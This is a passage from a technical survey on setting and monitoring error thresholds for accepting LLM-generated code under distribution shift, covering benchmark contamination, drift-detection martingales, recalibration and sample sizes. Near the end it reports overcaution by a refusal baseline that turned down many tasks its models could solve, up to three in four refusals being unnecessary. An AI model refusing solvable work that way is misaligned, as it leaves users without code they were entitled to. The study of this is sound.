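### Scores that recognise the problem instead of the program

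An AUROC computed over many problems reflects both how well a score distinguishes problems that the model usually solves and how well it distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones for the same problem. To isolate the second ability, Campos and colleagues also computed an AUROC using only pairs of programs for the same problem. When the language changed, this within-problem AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64 for all the scores and both models, while the ordinary AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81. A within-problem AUROC of 0.6 means that, given one correct and one wrong program, choosing the higher-scoring one is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

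In another test, the researchers trained a probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the request, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.891 when the language stayed the same, compared with 0.886 for the probe that used the finished program. The earlier probe could therefore rank programs by correctness almost entirely from the user's request.

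A score like this can still help decide which problems need testing, as the researchers suggest. But it makes a threshold vulnerable to concept shift, because the request stays the same when a library update breaks the code.

### Changes of project, author and release

*Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how such scores behave as code changes. The study used Java code from seven open-source projects and tested shifts to later releases of the same projects, to other projects and to other authors, each at three strengths. CodeLlama-7B, a 2023 model, had to fill in a missing token or name a method. The results are therefore dated, and they don't cover whole programs that pass or fail tests.

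As the shift grew, predictions became less accurate and the scores became worse at detecting mistakes. Withholding the most uncertain predictions improved the accuracy of the rest, even under the strongest shift. Averaging several independently trained models was more robust than rescaling one model's probabilities, but took about 50 times the computing time of the basic model.

The study also shows that the size of a shift in token frequencies poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost. Li and colleagues measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 1.99 for a move to the most different project and 0.32 for a move to the latest release. Yet the accuracy measure for token completion fell by 3.3 points on the other project and 4.4 points on the latest release. For method naming, the losses were 6.8 points on the other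 project and 1.2 points on the latest release.

Later work explains why rescaling a score helps so little. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) evaluated thirteen uncertainty scores on seven code models. The tasks were vulnerability detection and defect prediction, so the models classified existing code rather than writing it. The average gap between a score, read as a probability, and the actual share of correct predictions reached 49 percentage points for vulnerability detection and 72 for defect prediction. Many of the same scores still ranked predictions fairly well.

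Standard rescaling methods often reduced the gap to a few points without making the accepted predictions more accurate. For the CodeBERT model, the gap for an entropy-based score fell from 12.9 to 2.2 points, while the average accuracy over all acceptance rates stayed at about 75%. Accuracy did not improve because a strictly increasing function preserves the order of the scores, so an operator who accepts the top 30% accepts the same predictions before and after rescaling. Some methods also map many different scores to the same value, so a threshold at that value accepts or withholds all of those predictions together.

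If every score can serve as a threshold, the rank rule and Learn Then Test also use only the order of the calibration scores, so rescaling before calibration does not change their decisions. Rescaling could help after a shift if the operator fits the new scale to outcomes from the new problems, but the operator could also use those outcomes to set a new threshold directly. Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test any shift, and none of their models had more than 7 billion parameters.

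### Calibration problems that the generator has already seen

A threshold can be wrong from the start if the generator was trained on the calibration problems. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration programs, of which 200 are memorised solutions and all correct. Of the other 100, 12 are wrong. The measured error rate is 12/300, or 4%, but on new problems it will be closer to 12%. The threshold is too lenient because many of the high-scoring programs were correct only through memorisation, which won't help on new problems. Testing more problems from the same source would make the operator more confident in the 4% figure without correcting it.

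Results for models released in 2024 suggest that such gaps can be large. *ELABORATION* (2025) compares contest problems that a model may have seen in training with problems that it cannot have seen. GPT-4o solved 50.6% of the possibly seen problems and 38.7% of the new ones, while o1-mini solved 66.7% and 59.3%. If a threshold accepts 60% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, as assumed earlier, 14% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong on the possibly seen problems and 21% on the new ones.

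New problems may also be harder. In *ELABORATION*, GPT-4o's pass rate fell at every difficulty level, from 80.4% to 74.1% on easy problems and from 50.5% to 31.7% on medium ones, so a different mix of difficulty levels can't explain the whole drop. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages. In Java, GPT-4o passed 52.0% of tasks released before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones. Its pass rate in Scala dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its rates in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data, stayed low and stable. Harder tasks alone would probably have lowered the pass rate in all four languages, although the rates in OCaml and Haskell had less room to fall. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o also did worse on newer problems, solving 82.4% of those from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024.

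More recent models show the same pattern on bug-fixing tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removes contaminated cases from two benchmarks and recalculates the results of the ten best systems on each. On SWE-bench Verified, where seven of the ten used Claude 4 models from 2025, success rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, with older models and harder tasks, they fell by up to 55.9%. Even the smaller effect matters for a strict limit. If a generator's pass rate falls by a tenth, from 75% to 67.5%, the error rate at the threshold assumed above rises from 5.3% to 7.4%.

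Exposure can also change the scores themselves. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested this on forecasting questions, some of which had been resolved before the models' training cutoffs. Every model with enough of these older questions was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on them than on later ones, and two Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities on them. If code models behave similarly, an old calibration set will differ from new problems in both pass rate and score distribution, and a correction for label shift would fail.

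Popular benchmarks have also become poor calibration sets because the best systems fail so few of their tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the best system solved 97% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, leaving 15 failures. With an error limit of 5% and δ at 10%, the binomial bound from the earlier sections allows 18 errors in 500, so an operator could calibrate on this benchmark and get a threshold that accepts everything. The guarantee would be valid for tasks like those in the benchmark but would provide little information about the error rate on the operator's own tasks.

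According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, only dated, held-out or new benchmarks offer any protection for models with training cutoffs in 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro's last set covers July to September 2025, so an operator would have to collect problems from contests held after the generator's cutoff. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live are still adding tasks. An operator's own unpublished problems are probably better than either, because they also resemble the problems the system will be given.

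The results by Campos and colleagues contain a small comparison over time. Qwen3-Coder passed 55.3% on LiveCodeBench as a whole but 41.7% on the Python problems from October 2024 onwards. The error rate among its programs with a Yes was 24% on the whole benchmark and 32% on the recent problems. For gpt-oss the difference was only one point. The whole benchmark includes the recent problems, so the gap between old and new problems is probably larger than these differences. The results don't show whether the gap exists because Qwen3-Coder had seen the older problems or because the recent ones are harder. In either case, a threshold calibrated on the older problems would be too lenient for the recent ones.

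### The experiment that is missing

The direct way to test whether a threshold keeps its meaning is to choose it on one set of problems, apply it unchanged to another and report the error rate among accepted code. Studies of generalisation often do something easier. For example, *SIEVES* (2026), which covers questions about images, uses a common measure, the largest acceptance rate that any threshold achieves at a given error rate. Finding that threshold requires the correct answers to the test questions, which an operator doesn't have for new problems.

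A few studies outside code have moved fixed thresholds, with mixed results:

- *CARE* (2026) limits omissions in medical summaries. Thresholds set on one data set and applied to another stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 cases, and the exception reached 15.5%. The original thresholds had error rates well below the target, and this margin absorbed much of the shift. The paper still advises recalibration, because the guarantee no longer applies and the moved thresholds are inefficient.
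- *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds for factual claims on one benchmark and applies them to another. The error rates were worse than on the original benchmark but stayed broadly in line with the targets.
- *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests systems that make decisions with language models. With a target of 10%, thresholds from split conformal prediction gave average error rates among answered questions of 24.5% and 12.1% for two models on shifted data. Part of this excess was to be expected even without a shift, because the method controls coverage and not errors among accepted answers.

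For code, *AdaDec* (2025) offers a partial counterexample. It uses a threshold on a small model's uncertainty to decide when to look further ahead before choosing the next token. The best thresholds for two sets of data-science tasks differed from the general one by only 0.011 and 0.067, and changes of up to 0.1 had little effect on performance. But a bad threshold here mainly wastes computation or misses a chance to improve the code, rather than letting a wrong program through unchecked. The closest test of acceptance itself is still CodeRefuser's move from MBPP to HumanEval, but that paper does not report the average risk after the move.

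A decisive experiment would test current generators on problems from after their training cutoffs. It would score programs by token probabilities, the model's own confidence and agreement between executed programs, and set a threshold on each score for a fixed error limit, such as 5%. It would then apply each threshold unchanged to another benchmark, another language and later problems, and repeat each test in the opposite direction, using calibration sets of equal size. It would report the error rate among accepted code, the acceptance rate, and the shares of correct and wrong programs accepted. Recalibrating the threshold for each target would show how much code the old threshold withholds unnecessarily.

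The experiment would need more problems than most benchmarks contain. Distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 5% one nearly nine times in ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 240 accepted programs. If 30% of programs are accepted, that requires about 800 problems for each target, compared with the 454 that Campos and colleagues had for each language.

Each score may need a different remedy. If the error rate stays within the limit on every target, an operator can keep the threshold. If the error rate rises but the threshold still accepts the same share of correct programs and the same share of wrong ones, the operator can correct for the rise with just an estimate of the new pass rate. Those shares did change for the models' own verdicts. If they change and reweighting the calibration problems by kind does not account for it, the operator needs test results from the new problems.

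## Whether harmful drift can be detected without trusted tests

Trusted tests show whether a threshold still holds, but someone has to write them for each new problem. A monitor that used only the requests, programs and scores would take almost no effort to run. It could detect a change in the problems, but such a change doesn't show whether the error rate among accepted code has risen. In the running example, a change in the mix of problems could raise the error rate to 16% or lower it to 2%, and the library release raised it without any change in the mix.

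### Comparing old problems with new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of problems could have come from the same source. Suppose 12 of 50 new problems call a library, compared with 100 of the 1,000 calibration problems. The operator pools all 1,050 problems, repeatedly draws 50 at random, and counts how often a draw contains at least 12 problems that call a library. This happens in fewer than 1% of draws, so the mix has probably changed.

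The same test gives about equally strong evidence of change whether 24% of the 50 new problems call a library or none do. The error rate among accepted code would be 8.7% in the first case and 2% in the second, so the strength of the evidence doesn't show whether errors have risen or fallen.

The classifier that estimates weights for covariate shift can also test whether whole problem descriptions have changed, if the operator checks that it does better than chance on requests it has not seen. This test can detect changes that nobody thought to count, including harmless ones.

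The score distribution and the acceptance rate are closer to the decision, but they can also mislead. In the running example, the acceptance rate stays the same when the mix changes. In the study by Campos and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder approved more of its own programs on the benchmark where fewer were correct, so an operator who watched only the approvals would have concluded that the code was getting better.

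Two-sample tests also work poorly on a continuous stream of problems. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, point out that the operator must fix the sample size in advance without knowing how much data is needed to detect a given shift. Repeating the test as data arrive requires a correction that makes each test less likely to detect a real shift. Without that correction, an operator who runs an independent test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

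### How ranks become evidence

Conformal test martingales don't need a fixed sample size because they update the evidence of drift after every new problem. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use them in *Retrain or not retrain* to decide when a model needs retraining.

The operator first chooses a number that describes each problem, such as the distance from its description to the nearest one in a separate reference set. When a new problem arrives, the operator ranks its number among all n numbers so far, including its own. If r of them are lower and there are no ties, the p-value is

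p = (r + θ) / n,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The third-lowest of ten numbers gives a p-value between 0.2 and 0.3.

If the problems are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent, a result Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to 2002 work by Vovk. After a shift, new problems tend to rank near one end, so their p-values cluster.

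The bets exploit this bunching. Starting with an imaginary capital of 1, the operator multiplies it after each problem by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The factor averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread. As with the bets on audited outcomes, the capital then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the operator continues.

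The operator does not know in advance which way the problems will shift, so Vovk and colleagues split the capital equally among the three values of ε and redistribute 1% of it at every step. Most of the capital stays with the winning bet, but some remains on the others in case the direction changes.

In the running example, the number could be 0 for a library problem and 1 for an algorithmic one, with θ also breaking the ties. When the library share jumps to 50%, about half of the p-values fall below roughly 0.1. If the betting starts then, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 45 new problems, without anyone having to test a program.

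According to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), the guarantee holds only if the decision to stop betting depends on the p-values alone. An operator who reads the incoming requests and stops when they look unusual loses the guarantee. This restriction follows from how the method works, which is by discarding everything except the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale built on the full data would have constant capital under exchangeability, so it could never detect anything.

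Vovk and colleagues tried the method on a model that had learned to predict the quality of white wine and was then given red wine. When the method tracked each wine's distance to the nearest training example, which does not depend on the quality ratings, it raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. When it tracked prediction errors, it took between 55 and 720, depending on the model and the error measure. The distance-based alarm was faster but is weaker evidence of harm. Tracking errors does not raise an alarm if the model still predicts well after its inputs change, and Vovk and colleagues consider this right because the model needs no retraining.

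Quiet periods delay later alarms here too. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by comparing the current capital with its value at every earlier time.

Replacing the generator can also trigger an alarm, because the scores the operator monitors may change even though users' requests do not. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related difficulty, in which the monitored learner itself produces the scores that are supposed to be exchangeable.

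### Benign and harmful shifts

An ordinary martingale raises an alarm for any lasting change that affects the ranks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces needless alarms by combining two martingales. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system starts to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, as in the correction for covariate shift. The second uses scores that depend on the true outcomes, and weights its p-values by these estimates. The weighted p-values stay evenly spread if the weights are right and the outcomes for a given input have not changed.

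The combination of alarms suggests a diagnosis:

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on outcomes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Covariate shift that the weights can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

In an experiment with data on medical spending, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 observations. Coverage did not fall below its target of 90%, but an ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. With photographs, the weighted martingale raised an alarm for severe changes in brightness but not for mild or moderate ones.

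For code, only the martingale on inputs works without trusted tests. On its own, it cannot distinguish between the first two rows of the table, and it misses concept shift completely. On three tabular data sets, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116 to 190 outcomes to detect a concept shift, whereas the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when restarting versions of both methods were compared. An operator would still have to obtain a trusted outcome for every monitored problem.

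"Benign" here also assumes that the system uses the weights to correct its acceptance threshold. In the running example, the weights 5 and 0.556 match the new mix exactly, so the weighted martingale would raise no alarm. But if the operator keeps the old threshold, 16% of accepted programs are still wrong.

### Predicting errors instead of observing them

Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways to do this. One of them chooses a confidence level on old data so that the share of predictions above it equals the measured accuracy. The share of predictions above that level on new data is then the estimated accuracy on that data.

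Across the methods and data sets, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy ranged from 0.7 to 44.5 percentage points. Rescaling the confidences usually helped, but an operator can't tell how far off the estimate is in a particular case without outcomes. For one tissue-image model, accuracy fell from 99% at the original hospital to 85% at another. Without rescaling, the method that uses a chosen confidence level was off by 12.9 points, almost the whole drop.

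Amoukou and colleagues estimate less and get more reliable alarms. They train a second model to predict the main model's errors, then use tested data to choose a cut-off above which a prediction counts as suspicious. In production, they follow the share of suspicious cases. If outcomes are simply right or wrong, their reasoning is

share wrong ≥ share suspicious − share suspicious but right.

The operator can observe the share of cases that are suspicious, but not how many of those cases are right. The method therefore uses the share of suspicious cases that were right during calibration and assumes that this share has not grown. If this assumption holds, the probability of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

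The assumption can fail in the running example. Suppose the error predictor marks every accepted library program as suspicious, and no others. In calibration, 50 of the 500 accepted programs are suspicious, and 35 of those are right, which is 7% of all accepted programs. When the library share rises to 50%, half of the accepted programs are suspicious, and the formula puts the error rate at 43% or more. The actual rate is 16%. An alarm is justified, but the bound is wrong because programs that are suspicious but right have grown from 7% to 35% of all accepted programs.

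After the library release, the formula fails in the other direction. The true error rate rises from 4.8% to 9.8%, but the share of suspicious programs is still 10%, so the estimated minimum stays at 3% and the method raises no alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues left groups of cases out of the main model's training data and later brought them back. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they used the average predicted error directly, they detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. These shifts suit an error predictor because the main model is weak on groups that the predictor can recognise from the inputs. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, although 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm is therefore worth following up, but the lack of one is weak evidence that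 no harmful shift has occurred.

### Two deployments that look the same

Better statistics cannot close this gap, because two deployments can produce identical data and still accept different numbers of wrong programs. For example, two deployments of the running system could receive the same 1,000 requests, generate the same programs, compute the same scores and accept the same 500 programs. In deployment A, the library still has its old functions and 24 accepted programs are wrong, while in deployment B, a new release has renamed some functions and 49 are wrong.

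Any monitor that uses only requests, programs and scores receives identical data from A and B. Even if it makes random choices, a monitor with a 5% probability of a false alarm in A has a 5% probability of a true alarm in B. More requests do not help, because they are also identical in A and B.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general version of this for prediction sets that must cover every class. They assume unlimited labelled data from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled data from after it, and construct two situations that agree with all this data but require different thresholds.

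The argument also applies to accepting code, with correct and wrong programs as the two classes. Suppose 20% of new programs call a certain library and have low scores, and another 20% are correct programs with higher scores. The low-scoring library programs are all correct in situation A and all wrong in situation B. An operator who wants to accept at least 90% of correct programs in either situation must accept at least 80% of the library programs, because they make up half of the correct programs in A. In B, the system then accepts wrong library programs on 16% of all problems. An operator who wants a low error rate in either situation must withhold almost all of the library programs, even in A, where they are all correct.

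Han and colleagues stress that this does not rule out methods that assume a particular kind of shift. Unlabelled data can be enough under pure covariate shift or label shift, but it cannot confirm that the shift is one of these.

The paper also gives an estimate of how many labels from the new distribution are needed to set the thresholds. For K classes and a tolerated error of ε in each threshold, the number of labels per class grows in proportion to (log K)/ε² at a fixed confidence level, so halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many labels.

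Their experiments on images and recordings of human movement show how unpredictable the old thresholds can be. When the recordings came from a different sensor, coverage was about 50% instead of 90%, and using a separate threshold for each class did not help. When a classifier moved from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds raised the worst class's coverage from 46% to 62% but made the prediction sets almost three times as large.

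### What running the code adds

A program can be run, unlike an image label, and a crash on a valid input is an error whatever the correct output would have been. In deployment B, programs that call a renamed function crash, so a monitor that runs them can distinguish B from A.

The operator can also rerun the calibration programs after every library release. Their trusted tests already exist, so this requires only computing time. In the running example, the number of failures among the 50 accepted library programs would rise from 15 to 40. This check covers only the libraries and functions that the calibration set uses.

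The monitor can't detect some changes even when it runs every program. Suppose users ask for programs that add sales tax to an invoice, and the generator writes the tax rate into the code. When the government changes the rate, the requests, programs, scores and outputs all stay the same, but the programs are now wrong. The operator needs a test with the new correct amount to detect the error.

A language model can write such tests, including the expected outputs, but they are a poor substitute for trusted ones. Zhou and colleagues compared CodeRefuser with a baseline that used unfiltered generated tests. The baseline estimated how often a model fails a task and refused the task if the estimate was too high. The table gives the precision of the baseline's refusals and the recall implied by the published scores, for models from before 2025.

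| Model | Precision, HumanEval | Recall, HumanEval | Precision, MBPP | Recall, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39% | 93% | 41% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 24% | 90% | 32% | 86% |
| CodeLlama | 72% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| WizardCoder | 35% | 94% | 36% | 91% |

The baseline caught most tasks that were too hard, but it also refused many that the model could solve. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, three out of four refusals were unnecessary. For CodeLlama, the baseline's precision was 72%, but two scores that never ran the code had almost the same precision. Another baseline, which assumed generated tests were correct when judging single programs, did about as badly.

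Faulty tests could still reveal drift if their faults stayed constant, since the operator would look for a rise in the failure rate. But the faults make that rise harder to detect. Suppose generated tests reject 30% of correct programs and 90% of wrong ones. When the true error rate rises from 4.8% to 9.8%, the share of programs that fail rises only from 32.9% to 35.9%. Detecting the drift nine times in ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 2,100 programs, compared with about 210 with trusted tests.

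The tests' faults may also change with the problems. If new requests are vaguer and the tests begin to reject 35% of correct programs, the measured failure rate rises by almost five points even if no more programs are wrong.

A worse problem arises when the generator and the test writer make the same mistake. This can happen in several ways:

- Both misread an ambiguous request, so the test expects the wrong output that the program produces.
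- Both rely on the same outdated fact, such as the old tax rate.
- The test computes its expected output with the same library function as the program, so a change in that function affects both equally.

In each case the wrong program passes. If a shift adds only errors of this kind, the failure rate on generated tests stays the same no matter how many tests the model writes. When the score measures agreement, such errors are probably more common among accepted programs than among all programs, because shared mistakes, unlike isolated ones, do not lower the score.

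Using a different model to write the tests should help. In the ensemble experiment described earlier, programs from two different models were much less likely to share a wrong behaviour than programs from the same model. But two models can still misread the same request or use the same outdated tax rate. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often generators and test writers share errors, so it is unknown how many errors the tests would miss for this reason.

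### Which alarms justify which response

An unnecessary stop makes people do work the system could have done, whereas testing a few dozen accepted programs takes comparatively little effort. An alarm should therefore stop acceptance only if it shows that code is wrong or that calibration gives no information about it.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The mix of known kinds of problem has changed | Test a sample of accepted programs |
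| The scores or the acceptance rate have changed | Test a sample of accepted programs |
| Predicted errors or failures on generated tests have increased | Test a sample of accepted programs soon |
| A kind of problem appears that calibration did not contain | Stop accepting that kind |
| Accepted programs crash on valid inputs after a library release | Stop accepting code that uses the library |
| Audited failures show that the error rate is above the limit | Stop accepting code of the affected kinds |

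When the mix of known kinds of problem changes, the operator can first reweight the calibration results to match the new mix. If the resulting error estimate is high, like the 16% in the running example, that is enough reason to withhold library code while the tests run. The tests are still needed when the estimate is low, because the error rate within a kind may also have changed.

The sample should include more programs from the kinds that have become more common, weighted as in the random audits. The results can also show where failures occur. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled sample from the new distribution to train a model that predicts where an older classifier will fail. They reserve part of the sample for calibration. Their method assumes nothing about the type of shift because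 it learns from failures that have occurred under the new conditions.

None of the experiments with martingales or error predictors used generated code, so their detection times may be different for code. The limit shown by the two deployments still holds for generated code, so an operator cannot treat the absence of alarms as evidence that the threshold still works. Some random audits have to continue even when no monitor raises an alarm, because otherwise an error like the old tax rate could persist until a user notices it.

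## When recalibration is required and how many tested problems it takes

Recalibration means setting the threshold again from newly tested problems. An alarm from audited failures is one reason to recalibrate, but a team often knows about a change earlier, such as when it replaces its model or starts accepting requests for Rust code. It can then recalibrate before the change reaches users. The work required depends on how much of the old calibration set still applies, since its problems, programs and test results can go out of date separately.

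| What changed | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of familiar kinds of problem, in a known way | Reweight the old results and test a small sample as a check | The chance of correct code within each kind may be the same as before |
| A new programming language or kind of task | Test new problems of that kind | The calibration set has no outcomes for it |
| The model, the prompt, the temperature or a tool the model uses | Generate and test new programs, if possible for the old problems | Both the programs and their scores change |
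| The tests or the definition of correctness | Run the new tests on the stored programs | Some programs change from correct to wrong, or the reverse |
| Nothing known, but an outcome alarm has sounded | Test a fresh sample of current problems | There is strong evidence that the error rate is above the limit, but the cause is unknown |

Except in the first case, the operator then sets the threshold again. A new kind of task can make the old threshold too lenient or too strict. *SCOPE* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better and withhold doubtful verdicts, with a 10% limit on errors. Thresholds set on an easier benchmark gave error rates of up to 20% on harder ones. Thresholds set on harder benchmarks gave error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on easier ones, so the models withheld more verdicts than necessary.

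The operator may be able to keep the score and replace only the threshold. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) estimates how people would rate language models, using other models as judges. When applied to a new collection of comparisons, the scale previously fitted to the judges' scores had an average error of 23.9 rating points, compared with 23.0 for a scale fitted on that collection. But the old conformal threshold covered only 71.2% of the ratings instead of 90%. Resetting only the threshold on the new collection raised coverage to 94.0%.

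### A changed generator

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured what happens when the settings for running a model change but the trained model, prompt and tasks stay the same. They tested twelve combinations of temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2) and quantization, the number format for the model's weights (16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit). They used eight small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and four tasks with a fixed list of possible answers.

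The table shows the coverage of prediction sets with a 90% target, averaged over the eight models. The models always ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, and only the settings used for calibration differed.

| Task | Calibrated on the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
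| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Lowering the temperature can make a threshold reject a right answer it previously accepted, even if the question and model stay the same. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 20% at temperature 1 and the only other answer has 80%, so the odds are 1 to 4. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 1 to 16, which lowers the right answer's probability to about 6%. A threshold that just admitted this answer at temperature 1 would now exclude it.

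The loss in coverage is hard to predict. For one model on DBPedia-14, calibrating on other settings raised average coverage from 90.8% to 94.6%. Another comparison on the same task averaged coverage over the temperatures in use. There, the worst calibration setting gave 22% coverage for one model and 89% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that an operator could use to predict which changes are harmless.

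Calibrating on the settings in use kept coverage close to its target, but pooling calibration data from all twelve combinations gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro in the case above. Pooling guarantees coverage only on average over a stable mix of settings, so coverage can be much lower for one of them. A third approach calibrates a threshold for each combination and uses the most lenient one. This guarantees 90% coverage under each of the twelve, and it restored coverage for nearly all models and tasks. For one model, however, the average set on MMLU-Pro grew from 7.0 to 8.7 answers out of a possible ten.

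An operator who accepts single programs can't use this third approach, because the most lenient threshold would let more wrong code through. Instead, the operator can choose one threshold and test it under every setting the system might use. If the threshold must pass every test, each test can use the full δ, because a threshold that is too lenient under one setting has at most a δ probability of passing that setting's test, and so at most that probability of passing them all.

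The audit included no code. With code, temperature can also do harm by changing which programs the generator writes. At temperatures near zero, repeated attempts at a problem are almost identical, so a score based on agreement will be close to its maximum even when the program is wrong.

Further training of the model is another reason to recalibrate. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does when a model is repeatedly fine-tuned, so a stable pass rate does not justify keeping the old threshold. The paper recommends holding out a small set of problems for each task and resetting the threshold after every update. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that recalibrating after a prompt change can restore the guarantees of their method, which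 sets thresholds for groups of multiple-choice questions.

If the users and their tasks have not changed, the operator can recalibrate for a new generator by having it write programs for the old calibration problems and running the existing trusted tests. This takes only computing time, but it works only if the new model did not train on those problems and nobody used them to tune the new prompt.

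### Changed tests

Tests can be wrong too, and correcting them changes the measured error rate at every threshold. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct programs. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. The other 5.1% had various faults. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct program that gives the function a different name fails before the tests run.

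The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, which is at least 16.4% of all 500. The best system scored 97%, so it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of these 82. Memory may have helped, since OpenAI found that each model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model that remembers a hidden function name can pass a test that a correct program without that name would fail.

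Tests that reject correct programs make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. In the running example, 24 of 500 accepted programs failed, which was too many to guarantee a 5% limit with 90% confidence. If ten of those 24 programs turn out to be correct, 14 errors remain, and the threshold qualifies because the guarantee allows up to 18.

The opposite fault, tests that check too little and so let incomplete programs pass, is more dangerous. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%. If ten of the programs that passed in the running example were incomplete, the number of errors would rise from 24 to 34 and the error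 rate to 6.8%.

An operator who kept the generated programs can simply run the corrected tests on them. The operator can also recheck the saved programs against a stricter definition of correctness, such as one that counts insecure code as wrong.

### The number of tested problems

A single threshold chosen in advance requires the fewest tested problems. If its true error rate were ε, the probability that n accepted programs all pass their tests would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. If all n do pass and this probability is at most δ, the operator can certify the limit ε with confidence 1 − δ. With a limit of 5% and δ at 10%, n must be at least 45, because 0.95⁴⁵ is about 9.9%. With a limit of 1% and the same δ, n must be at least 230.

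The system does not accept code for every problem, so the operator has to collect more problems than the number of accepted programs needed. In one experiment by Jeong and colleagues, GPT-4o had an acceptance rate of 0.337. At that rate, getting 45 accepted programs takes about 134 problems, and getting 230 takes about 683.

Any failures raise the numbers. The table uses the binomial bound with 90% confidence.

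| Failures among accepted programs | Accepted programs for a 5% limit | Problems at a rate of 0.337 | Accepted programs for a 1% limit | Problems at a rate of 0.337 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 134 | 230 | 683 |
| 1 | 77 | 229 | 388 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 105 | 312 | 531 | 1,576 |
| 5 | 184 | 546 | 926 | 2,748 |

These problem counts are probably too low for a strict error limit. GPT-4o's acceptance rate of 0.337 was for a limit of 30%, and a stricter limit would accept fewer programs. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate was 0.076 at a limit of 15%. At that rate, getting even 45 accepted programs would take about 593 problems.

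The numbers are also averages, so about half of all samples of 134 problems will contain fewer than 45 accepted programs. The operator can keep collecting problems until 45 programs are accepted, since this stopping rule does not depend on the test results. If the threshold is fixed, only accepted programs need tests, so the operator may have to test programs for just 45 of the 134 problems.

An operator should plan for some failures. If the true error rate is 2%, well within a 5% limit, the chance that 45 programs all pass is only about 40%. At the same error rate, testing 184 accepted programs and allowing up to five failures succeeds about 83% of the time.

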